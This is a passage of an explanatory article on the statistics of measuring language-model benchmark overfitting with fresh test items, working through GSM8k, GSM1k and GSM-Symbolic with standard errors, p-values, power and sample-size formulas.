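# Sample size, noise and confidence intervals when estimating overfitting from fresh test items

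## What a score drop on fresh items is meant to measure

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of items with known answers. A model's score is the percentage of items it gets right. Most benchmarks are public, and their items, usually with the answers, can be downloaded from the internet, where developers also collect text to train models. A high score on a public benchmark can therefore come partly from skill at that kind of problem and partly from familiarity with that particular test. Overfitting is the part of the score that comes from familiarity and disappears on new problems.

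The main example here is GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A typical one is to work out how many pages someone writes in a year, given the length of a letter, the number of friends who receive it and the number of times a week it goes out. Researchers report scores on the test portion, which has 1,319 problems according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026).

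Overfitting can inflate a GSM8k score in several ways. The test problems and their answers may be in the training text, so that the model can recall an answer without working it out. Developers may also collect training data that closely resembles the test, or compare several saved versions of a model and release the one with the best GSM8k score. Both practices can inflate the score even if the model was not trained on any test problems. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) puts the share of GSM8k problems with critical errors below 2%. When the error is in the answer key, a model that has memorised the key is marked right on a problem where the correct answer would be marked wrong.

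Familiarity with the public test items helps a model little on new ones, so researchers write a fresh set, matched to the public set in content and difficulty, and run the same model on both. The gap is the public score minus the fresh score, in percentage points, and is positive when the model does worse on the fresh items.

### Overfitting and the observed gap

Overfitting is the model's score on the public items minus the score the same model would have had on those items without exposure to them or tuning against them. Training on GSM8k problems may teach a model some arithmetic as well as some answers. The arithmetic carries over to new problems, so it counts as skill and belongs in both scores. Overfitting includes only the advantage that does not carry over to equivalent new items.

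The definition limits how large overfitting can be. If a model could solve 97% of the public items without having seen them, overfitting can add at most 3 points to its score, however many times the items appeared in its training data.

Nobody can observe a released model's unexposed score, because no unexposed version of the model exists. In an experiment, researchers can train one. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* starts from three open base models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-4-E2B and Pythia-12B) and trains a clean version of each on general instructions plus problems from GSM8k's training portion. It then uses the test problems to produce contaminated versions. Comparing a model's clean and contaminated versions on the same test problems is about as close as anyone can get to measuring overfitting directly.

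An outsider who tests a commercial model has no such pair and has to use the fresh score as a substitute for the missing one. The substitute differs from the real thing in several ways, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let U be the average score the unexposed model would get over every problem that GSM8k's writers might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of any test like this, as a random draw from a large unseen pool, since the skill of interest is skill on the pool. The two observed scores are then:

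public score = U + overfitting + i₁ + a₁

fresh score = U − d + i₂ + a₂

The terms i₁ and i₂ are item sampling error. The 1,319 problems in the public set may happen to suit this model slightly better than the pool does on average, and the fresh problems may happen to suit it slightly worse. The terms a₁ and a₂ are answer sampling error: many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a score depends a little on luck during the run. The term d is difficulty mismatch, the amount by which the unexposed model would average less on the pool that the fresh set's writers draw from. It is negative if their problems are easier. Subtracting the fresh score from the public score gives:

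gap = overfitting + d + (i₁ − i₂) + (a₁ − a₂)

Suppose a model has U at 72% and 4 points of overfitting. The particular public problems drawn happen to suit it, which adds 1 point, and luck in answering adds half a point, so its public score is 77.5%. The fresh problems are too hard in general, which lowers the score by 1 point, and the particular draw of them lowers it by another, so its fresh score is 70%. The researcher sees a gap of 7.5 points, but only 4 of those points are overfitting.

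Item sampling error shrinks as the sets grow, and answer sampling error shrinks when the model answers each item several times. Neither change reduces difficulty mismatch. If the fresh problems are slightly harder than the original ones, ten thousand of them would give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of overfitting and added difficulty, rather than overfitting alone.

The decomposition goes back to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They split each model's drop into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a generalization gap. The distribution gap is difficulty mismatch, and the generalization gap is the item sampling error of the new set. The adaptivity gap combines overfitting with the item sampling error of the old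 set, which was reasonable because their sets were large. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but they attributed the drops mainly to slightly harder images and thought overfitting was an unlikely cause. They also noted that with only one model, it is unclear how to tell overfitting from a difference between the sets, which applies to every fresh set since.

Arithmetic tests have the same ambiguity. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, lists four explanations that fit a gap on a matched fresh set equally well: memorised items, imperfect matching, fresh items that are harder in a way nobody matched for, and adaptation to the public test's surface conventions. Here, memorisation and adaptation to conventions count as overfitting, and the other two count as difficulty mismatch. The list leaves out chance, which is a serious omission for a fresh set of about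 a thousand items.

### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked GSM8k scores against a fresh test set, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. The team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and commissioned the new set, called GSM1k.

People wrote the whole test without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems of the same estimated difficulty and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps. The team requested problems of each step count in the proportions it had estimated for GSM8k. In one of the new problems, someone buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would bring a profit of $24. According to *Math*, Scale AI's leaderboard page for the test, the work involved 44 screened writers and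 took three weeks.

The writers drafted 2,108 problems. After a first review, a separate group of people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem where the two answers disagreed, which left 1,419. This step matters because a wrong answer key in the fresh set would lower every competent model's fresh score and look like overfitting. A quality audit reduced the set to 1,375. The remaining problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, and earlier work had found that language models make more errors with larger numbers, so the team dropped problems until the two distributions of answer size matched as closely as possible, leaving 1,205 in the final set.

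Zhang and colleagues matched step counts and answer sizes to try to eliminate any difference in difficulty between the sets. They also checked the match with human solvers and with two models that predate GSM8k, but they still describe the sets as "only highly similar, but not identically distributed".

Scores dropped by as much as 8 points on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size and release, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Frontier models (the most capable GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time) showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on the fresh problems. A drop did not mean that a model could not reason, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

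Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the frontier result. Strong models may be able to solve new problems regardless of what they saw in training, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test items out of the data. They lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and they think Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The ceiling on overfitting also supports this explanation. A model that can already solve nearly every problem gains almost nothing from having seen the answers, so a gap near zero is weak evidence about what was in its training data.

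Exposure to test problems was a poor guide to overfitting in other models too. The developers of the Llemma models found a small number of GSM8k problems in the training data, but the models showed minimal overfitting. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned a relatively low probability to the text of the test problems, which is a sign that it had not memorised them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training indirectly leaked correct chains of reasoning for GSM8k. This is a good reason to define overfitting by its effect on the score, as above, without specifying its cause.

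The team first kept GSM1k private to keep it out of training data. They promised to release it under the permissive MIT licence once three open models of different lineages had reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. Scale AI appears to have released the problems, though perhaps not on those terms. Its *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face contains a test set of the right order of magnitude, with questions and answers, but the licence field is blank and there is no calendar date to check against the deadline. Scale AI's leaderboard page still mentions only 50 public samples. As late as August 2026, Braun described GSM1k as "not redistributable", possibly because it has no stated licence.

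The GSM1k problems are now on the open internet, so they can no longer count as fresh for newly trained models. Even in 2024, their freshness rested on assumptions. To test closed models, the team had to send the problems to the developers' servers, and they set aside a few extra problems in case the rest leaked that way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore describes the design as minimising prior exposure rather than guaranteeing that no model had seen the problems.

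The best models also score close to the maximum on GSM1k. Five models on Scale AI's leaderboard scored above 95%, led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.6%, and Scale AI marked the page as deprecated as of January 2025. *Adaptive Coopetition* moved to a harder dataset because current models had so little room to improve on GSM8k. The published gaps cover models tested up to July 2024, so they don't describe current systems. GSM1k is still the best case to work through because its paper gives every model's scores and a z-score for each gap, which lets a reader redo the statistics.

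### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Deciding whether a drop is more than chance requires four ideas from statistics, which one invented example can introduce. Suppose a model would score exactly 80% on the pool of possible problems if it had not overfitted. It takes a fresh set of 400 items of the right difficulty and gets 308 right, or 77%. We want to know whether this 3-point drop is more than chance.

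The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if researchers repeated the whole measurement many times, here with a new draw of 400 items each time. For a score made of right and wrong answers to independent items, Miller gives the formula

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. When the model answers each item once, this covers item sampling error and answer sampling error together. With s at 0.80 and n at 400 it comes to 0.02, or 2 points. Scores of 78% or 82% would be entirely ordinary for this model, and about one score in twenty would fall more than 4 points from 80%.

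A 95% confidence interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. For the observed score of 77%, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the interval runs from about 73% to 81%. It contains 80%, so the data are compatible with no drop at all, but also with a drop of 7 points.

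The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the expected value as the one observed, if there were no real difference. The model scored 3 points, or 1.5 standard errors, below 80%, and chance alone produces a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. The 13% is how often an unchanged model would score at least this far from 80%, not the probability that this model is unchanged.

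Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. Suppose the model's true score on fresh items is 76%, a real drop of 4 points, and a researcher tests it on 400 items. The observed score has to be about 76% or lower to reach significance, which happens only about half the time, so the power is about 50%. A non-significant result from a test this small is therefore weak evidence that there was no drop.

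The same arithmetic reproduces the margins on Scale AI's leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.6% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of 0.52 points, and 1.96 times that is the published margin of 1.02 points. Weaker models have wider margins, up to 2.8 points for a score of 50%. Recht and colleagues had 10,000 new ImageNet images, which gave a margin of at most 1 point. They found drops of more than 10 points, so they could easily rule out chance. The largest drop on GSM1k is 8 points, and the GSM8k score used to calculate it also has sampling error.

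## The standard error of a gap between two sets of items

Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, has the largest gap on GSM1k. It solved 43.7% of the 1,319 GSM8k problems and 35.7% of the 1,205 GSM1k problems, a gap of 8.0 points. Both scores contain chance error, so the standard error of the gap must account for both.

Suppose the model has a probability p of solving a problem drawn at random from the pool. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the average result is p. The average of the squared results is also p, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so it is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance of the average over n independently drawn problems is p(1 − p)/n. This formula holds even though some problems are much easier than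 others, because p describes a random draw from the whole pool.

Subtracting one independent score from another adds their variances, since an error in either score moves the gap by the same amount. With s₁ and n₁ for the score and number of items on the public set, and s₂ and n₂ for the fresh set:

variance of the gap = s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂

The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. For Yi-6B-Chat, the standard error is 1.37 points for the public score, 1.38 for the fresh score and 1.94 for the gap. The gap is 8.0 points, so the z-score, which is the gap divided by its standard error, is about 4.1. The 95% confidence interval is 8.0 ± 3.8 points, or 4.2 to 11.8. Chance alone almost never produces a gap this large, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 11.

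Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different version, the two-proportion z-test. It tests the hypothesis that the model's true score is the same on both sets, so it estimates a single score from all 2,524 answers and uses that in both terms. The standard error becomes 1.95 points and z stays at about 4.1, compared with their printed value of 4.135. This and several other printed z-scores are about 1% higher than the values calculated from the published scores, perhaps because the team used a slightly different number of items, but the difference is too small to matter.

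### Why the public score's error counts

A score on GSM8k's test set contributes sampling error to the gap, even though the test problems never change. This is because the fresh set estimates what the unexposed model would average over the whole pool, not what it would score on those 1,319 problems. If they happen to be 2 points easier for the model than the pool is on average, the gap will be 2 points too large, and adding fresh problems will not correct it.

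Treating the public score as exact would shrink the standard error of Yi-6B-Chat's gap from 1.94 points to 1.38 and raise its z-score to 5.8. This gap is significant either way, but the mistake often changes whether a smaller gap is significant. A reader makes the same mistake by applying the margin on Scale AI's leaderboard to the difference between a published GSM8k score and the leaderboard's GSM1k score, because that margin covers only the GSM1k score.

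### The GSM1k p-values

The published results cover 63 models. In the six rows below, the scores, gaps and printed p-values come from Zhang and colleagues. The standard errors and intervals follow from the formula above, and the two-sided p-values follow from the printed z-scores.

| Model | Public score | Fresh score | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Printed p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
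| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 1.94 | 4.2 to 11.8 | 0.000 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 1.98 | 2.4 to 10.2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 68.5% | 65.0% | 3.5 | 1.88 | −0.2 to 7.2 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 1.39 | −0.1 to 5.3 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 1.02 | −1.8 to 2.2 | 0.413 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | 1.54 | −6.8 to −0.8 | 0.994 | 0.012 |

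The standard error is about 2 points for models that solve half the problems and about 1 point for models that solve 93%. A 3-point gap would therefore be significant for GPT-4o but not for Phi-2.

The paper describes its test as two-tailed, but the p-values in its table are from a one-sided test for a positive gap. Yi-34B-Chat has a z-score of 1.883, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.060, but the table lists half of that. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a z-score of −2.507, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012. The table lists 0.994, which is the probability of getting a z-score of −2.507 or higher by chance.

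By the printed p-values, 22 models have a positive gap that is significant at the 5% level, but only 17 do by two-sided p-values. The five that drop out, with two-sided p-values from 0.056 to 0.089, are Yi-34B-Chat, Mixtral-8x7B, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-12B. The two-sided test also makes the gaps for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL significant in the other direction, since both models scored better on the fresh problems. Neither count corrects for testing 63 models at once.

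A one-sided test is defensible here because overfitting can only raise the gap. But it lowers the z-score needed for significance from 1.96 to 1.645, so readers who rely on the word "significant" will think the evidence is stronger than it is. It also does not flag negative gaps that a two-sided test would find significant. Overfitting can't cause those gaps, so they are a useful warning that something else is affecting the scores, such as easier fresh problems or a quirk of the test settings.

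The correction matters most for the claim that the Mistral family overfits. Of the ten models in the table that are Mistral's own, three have significant gaps by the printed p-values, but only Mistral Medium's is significant by a two-sided test. The evidence that the family overfits is mainly that nine of the ten gaps are positive, and those ten results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same two sets of items.

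### Why pairing is not available

Two models that take the same test can be compared much more precisely. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' results on each item and averages those differences. If both models find the same items hard, an unusually hard draw lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the saving as

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance / n

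where the covariance measures how far the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If the two models' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example for that correlation puts the saving at one-third, but his own formula gives one-half.)

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses pairing to study contamination directly. It compares clean and contaminated versions of a model problem by problem on the same set, because some problems are easy or hard for every version.

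A fresh set has no such pairs, because the model answers two sets of different problems. Given the model's general ability, its result on a GSM8k problem doesn't help predict its result on any particular GSM1k problem, so the covariance is zero and doesn't reduce the variance of the gap.

Producing both sets by the same procedure doesn't pair their items either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested whether models notice that an engineering problem is physically impossible. They generated the solvable and impossible problems with the same program, but describe the problems as "independent draws, not matched pairs".

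Matching the sets as a whole reduces the standard error slightly. GSM1k has roughly GSM8k's mix of short and long problems, so the two sets can't differ much by chance in how many long problems they contain. The standard formula doesn't account for this, so it gives a standard error that is slightly too large. Suppose a model solves 90% of short problems and 60% of long ones, and each set is half short and half long. The correct standard error is then about 6% below the formula's. In practice the reduction is probably smaller, because Zhang and colleagues counted steps only roughly and warn that step count does not necessarily track difficulty.

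Researchers can pair results again when they compare the gaps of two models, because both models were tested on the same 2,524 problems. This requires each model's result on every problem, but the published table gives only totals.

### Fresh items made by rewriting old ones

Some researchers make fresh items by changing the names and numbers in public ones. They can then pair each new item with its original, which largely cancels differences in difficulty between originals.

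The usual analysis for one rewrite per original is McNemar's test, which sorts the pairs into four groups: the model solved both versions, neither, only the original, or only the rewrite. The first two groups carry no information about whether the score changed. If b is the number of pairs where the model solved only the original and c is the number where it solved only the rewrite, the test statistic is

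(b − c)² / (b + c)

as *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) sets out for comparing two agents on the same questions. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

If a model solves 80 of 100 original items and 72 of their 100 rewrites, an unpaired analysis gives a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 6.0 and a p-value of about 0.18. If the item-level results show that the model solved only the original in 10 pairs and only the rewrite in 2, McNemar's statistic is (10 − 2)²/12, or 5.3, which is significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the paired gap is 3.4 points, a little over half the unpaired figure.

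With so few informative pairs, an exact calculation is safer than the 3.84 threshold. If rewriting made no difference, each of the 12 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would happen 3.9% of the time. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this exact test to compare how often different kinds of pushback flip a model's answer. For one model, two kinds had flip rates less than a percentage point apart, but among the questions where only one of them worked, one kind had about 3 successes for every 10 of the other.

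*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses the same test to check whether rewriting clinical prompts affected agreement among annotators or models.

Researchers sometimes collect pairs and then ignore part of the pairing. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) ran 1,000 rewritten arithmetic problems alongside their originals and recorded whether each rewrite "broke" a correct answer, "fixed" a wrong one or left the result the same. The counts of broken and fixed answers are the b and c of McNemar's test. But it then compared three solving methods with a test for independent groups, although all three had worked on the same problems, as the paper acknowledges.

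### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analyses

The rewritten problems in that study came from GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates whose names and numbers can vary, then generated 50 new versions of each. This gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, each built from the same 100 templates. They tested 25 models and reported that scores were generally lower on the new versions than on the originals. They suggested contamination as one explanation and concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

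The statistical evidence for the drop was that a model's score on the originals often lay more than one standard deviation from the centre of its 50 new scores, usually above it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) object that one standard deviation is not a test of significance. Normally distributed results fall further than that from the centre about a third of the time. The spread of the 50 scores is a sensible basis for comparison, because all 50 sets share the originals' templates, but the cut-off should have been about two standard deviations.

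Ivanova and her co-authors would have preferred results on individual questions, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had published only overall scores. Ivanova's team therefore assumed that a given model was equally likely to answer any question correctly and used Fisher's exact test, an unpaired test that remains valid for small samples. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

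Those 21 results are weak evidence on whether the drop is real. For a model that scores 74% on only 100 originals, a gap must be almost 9 points to be significant in an unpaired test, so the test would miss most real drops of 5 points. Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a pattern across seven models, one from each of seven families or lines to limit the overlap between related models. They found a decline that was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. A second choice of seven, using the smallest models, gave somewhat weaker evidence.

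Their analysis also gives a reason to expect pairing to help. Llama3-8B-instruct scored 74% on the originals, and its scores on the 50 new sets ran from about 69% to 81%. If all questions were equally hard, 100 questions would give a wider 95% interval, about 65% to 82%. They think the new scores vary less because questions from the same template are correlated. The model reliably solves some templates and fails others, and a paired analysis would remove the variation between templates.

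A second objection is that the new questions may be harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues printed only one template in full. Its original question has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how two models' accuracy at addition falls as the numbers get larger, and used that to predict how often each model would get all the arithmetic in this template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's observed 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template isn't enough to establish the size of the effect for the whole benchmark, but it shows that a rewrite can change the difficulty even when each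 new item is paired with its original.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, filled in the missing data by rerunning 20 of the open models. They fitted a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty, which keeps each original grouped with its 50 variants. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of whole templates. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, before any correction for the number of models. That is a larger share than the unpaired tests found, as expected from a more sensitive method, although the models and runs differed.

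Długosz and colleagues also confirmed across the full dataset that, as suspected, the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. Adjusting for this removed significance in half of the remaining cases. They conclude that the original claim about reasoning rests on "shaky statistical ground". The evidence for a drop looks stronger than that, at least for some models, but much of the drop may come from harder arithmetic.

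Rewriting old problems hides some overfitting that no analysis can recover. A model that has memorised the steps of a GSM8k solution can often apply them to the same problem with new numbers. This is overfitting, because it would not help with an unrelated problem of equal difficulty, but it raises the score on the rewrites as well as the originals, so it does not show up in the gap. Zhang and colleagues argue for writing new problems from scratch because changing the numbers in old ones covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A set like GSM1k can detect more kinds of overfitting, but the standard error of the gap is larger.

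### Small sets and scores near 0% or 100%

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when a set is small or when nearly all its answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

In Yang and Wang's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beam designs when asked only whether a design was feasible. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a score of 100%, even though 20 designs can't show that the model would never miss one. Yang and Wang instead use the Wilson interval, which contains every true score that would not differ significantly from the observed one. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

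Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the usual 95% intervals miss the true score. They drew 100 true scores evenly between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items per test. The intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%.

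They deliberately avoid naming a size above which the usual formula is safe, because that also depends on the score. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* accepts the formula for sets as small as 125 items, provided the scores are well away from 0% and 100%. This is compatible with the simulation, where much of the shortfall comes from scores near those limits.

For a single score, there are three common replacements:

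- The Wilson interval is easy to calculate and close to its nominal coverage even for small sets.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval comes from exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true score at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of which true scores are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If all scores are equally plausible at first, the updated distribution after S right answers out of N is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The middle 95% of it is the interval.

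A gap needs an interval for the difference between two scores. Newcombe's method builds one from two Wilson intervals. If these run from l₁ to u₁ for the public score and from l₂ to u₂ for the fresh score, the limits are:

lower limit = gap − √( (s₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − s₂)² )

upper limit = gap + √( (u₁ − s₁)² + (s₂ − l₂)² )

The first line combines how much lower the public score could be with how much higher the fresh score could be, since both would shrink the gap. The second line does the opposite. Once the Wilson limits are calculated, the method takes two lines of arithmetic, though Bowyer and colleagues call it harder to implement than the alternatives.

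Suppose a model solves all 100 items in a small public set and 47 of 50 fresh items, a gap of 6 points. The usual formula assigns no error to the public score and gives an interval of −0.6 to 12.6, which includes zero. Newcombe's method gives 0.6 to 16.2, which excludes it. Fisher's exact test is consistent with Newcombe's result, since three wrong answers placed at random among the 150 items would all land in the fresh set only 3.6% of the time. Both limits of the usual interval are too low in this example.

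The Bayesian version draws a few thousand values from each score's beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The share of differences above zero is the probability that the true gap is positive, which a p-value does not provide. That probability depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a prior that treats all scores as equally likely, separately for each set, so that the data determine the result. For one model on two matched sets, this gives rather too much weight to large gaps, because it treats true scores of 90% and 20% as being as likely in advance as 90% and 88%. The choice of prior hardly matters with hundreds of items, but it can matter with 20.

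GSM1k is large enough for the usual formula in nearly every row. With 1,205 items, the interval for a single score extends below 0% only if the score is under about 0.3%. Only one published score is that low, GPT-2 XL's 0.2% under an alternative prompt. For Yi-6B-Chat, Newcombe's method and the usual formula give the same interval to one decimal place, 4.2 to 11.8 points.

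## How many fresh items are needed to detect a given gap

GSM1k has 1,205 problems, and most of the gaps measured with it have a standard error of 1 to 2 points. Someone planning a fresh test set has to start from the smallest gap worth finding and work out how many items to write.

A test for a gap can produce a false alarm, which is a significant result when the model's true gap is zero, or a miss, which is a non-significant result when the true gap is not zero. The true gap is the average over many repetitions, so it includes difficulty mismatch as well as overfitting. Researchers set the false alarm rate when they choose a significance level, usually 5%. The miss rate depends on how large the true gap is compared with its standard error. Power is the chance of avoiding a miss. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) follows the common convention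 that a study with less than 80% power is underpowered.

### The minimum detectable gap

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an observed gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the observed gaps fall below the threshold, so the power is only 50%. The power is similar for the 4-point drop in the earlier 400-item example.

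Reaching 80% power takes a larger true gap. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24. For a one-sided test with 80% power, like the one behind GSM1k's printed p-values, it is 2.49.

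The minimum detectable gap describes a test's design before the test is run. An observed gap of 2.2 standard errors is significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable gap, though a true gap of that size would reach significance only about 60% of the time.

### A sample-size formula for two sets of items

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models that answer the same questions. With one answer per question, it is

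n = 2.8² × v / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, as a fraction, and v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. In his worked example, v is 1/9 and δ is 0.03, so the test needs 969 questions. He concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

The formula needs two changes for one model tested on two sets. The sets share no questions, so the variances of the two scores add in full. There are also two set sizes, and the researcher can choose only one of them. With the notation of the previous section, the minimum detectable gap is

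δ = 2.8 × √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ )

and solving for the number of fresh items gives

n₂ = s₂(1 − s₂) / ( (δ/2.8)² − s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ )

Suppose a model scores about 80% and a researcher wants to detect a 5-point gap against GSM8k's 1,319 test problems. The variance of the measured gap can be at most (0.05/2.8)², or 0.000319. The public set contributes 0.16/1,319, or 0.000121, which leaves 0.000198 for the fresh set. Dividing 0.16 by 0.000198 gives about 810 fresh items. A 4-point gap takes about 1,900 items and a 3.5-point gap about 4,600.

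Miller's figure of 1,000 questions is too low for comparing a model's accuracy on original and fresh items. To detect a 3-point gap at 80% accuracy, each set would need about 2,800 items. His example needs fewer because the two models he compares tend to do badly on the same questions, and because answers are scored by the probability the model gives them, which varies less than a right-or-wrong score.

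*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that calculates power for language model tests, either with a formula for two proportions or by simulation. As described, its power function uses a single number of items, so the formula above fits better when the public set has a fixed size.

### The gaps that sets of different sizes can detect

The table compares fresh sets of several sizes with a public set of 1,319 items. Each cell gives, in percentage points, the smallest observed gap that is significant at the 5% level, followed by the true gap that researchers would detect 80% of the time.

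| Fresh items | 50% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.4 / 10.6 | 5.9 / 8.5 | 3.2 / 4.6 |
| 500 | 5.1 / 7.4 | 4.1 / 5.9 | 2.2 / 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 / 5.9 | 3.3 / 4.7 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| 1,205 (GSM1k) | 3.9 / 5.6 | 3.1 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 / 3.9 | 2.2 / 3.1 | 1.2 / 1.7 |

These figures assume independent items and one answer per item. Grouped items usually make the detectable gap larger, and averaging repeated answers makes it smaller.

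A fresh set of 200 items can reliably detect only very large gaps. At 50% accuracy, a set that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10.6 points. The largest gap on GSM1k was 8.0 points, for a model that solved fewer than half the problems.

GSM1k is too small to reliably detect many plausible gaps. If a model's accuracy is about 80% and its true gap is 3 points, a test on GSM1k has 47% power. At 50% accuracy, the power is about 33%. Many of the non-significant gaps in the published table could therefore reflect true gaps of 2 or 3 points.

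The table uses the same accuracy for both sets, which makes some of the figures too optimistic. A real gap moves a strong model's fresh score closer to 50%, where the standard error is larger. The effect is small at 80% accuracy with 1,000 items, where the minimum detectable gap rises from 4.7 to about 4.9 points. It is much larger for a model with a public score of 95% and 200 fresh items. A real gap of 4.6 points would put that model's fresh score at 90.4%, and the power would be roughly 60% or 70%, depending on the version of the test. The true minimum detectable gap in this case is between 5 and 6 points.

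### The limit set by the public set

Writing more fresh items has diminishing returns. At 80% accuracy, going from 200 items to 500 lowers the minimum detectable gap by 2.6 points, and going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by another 1.2 points. Adding unlimited items beyond 1,000 would lower it by only 1.6 points more.

Adding fresh items does not reduce the error in the public score. At 80% accuracy, that score has a standard error of 1.1 points. Even with unlimited fresh items, an observed gap must therefore exceed 2.2 points to be significant, and a true gap must be at least 3.1 points to be detected with 80% power.

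The denominator in the formula for n₂ reaches zero at this limit. The formula gives more than 100,000 fresh items for a target gap of 3.1 points and no valid answer for 3 points.

Smaller benchmarks have a larger minimum detectable gap. HumanEval, a Python programming test, has 164 problems. For a model that solves 80% of them, sampling noise in the public set alone makes the minimum detectable gap 8.8 points. Researchers therefore couldn't reliably detect a 5-point gap in a single model's HumanEval score, however many new problems they used.

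### Why significant gaps from small sets are too large

Low power also inflates the estimated gaps that reach significance. Suppose a model has a true gap of 3 points at 80% accuracy and is tested on 200 fresh items. The standard error is 3.0 points, so a positive estimate has to be at least 5.9 points to be significant, which is about twice the true gap.

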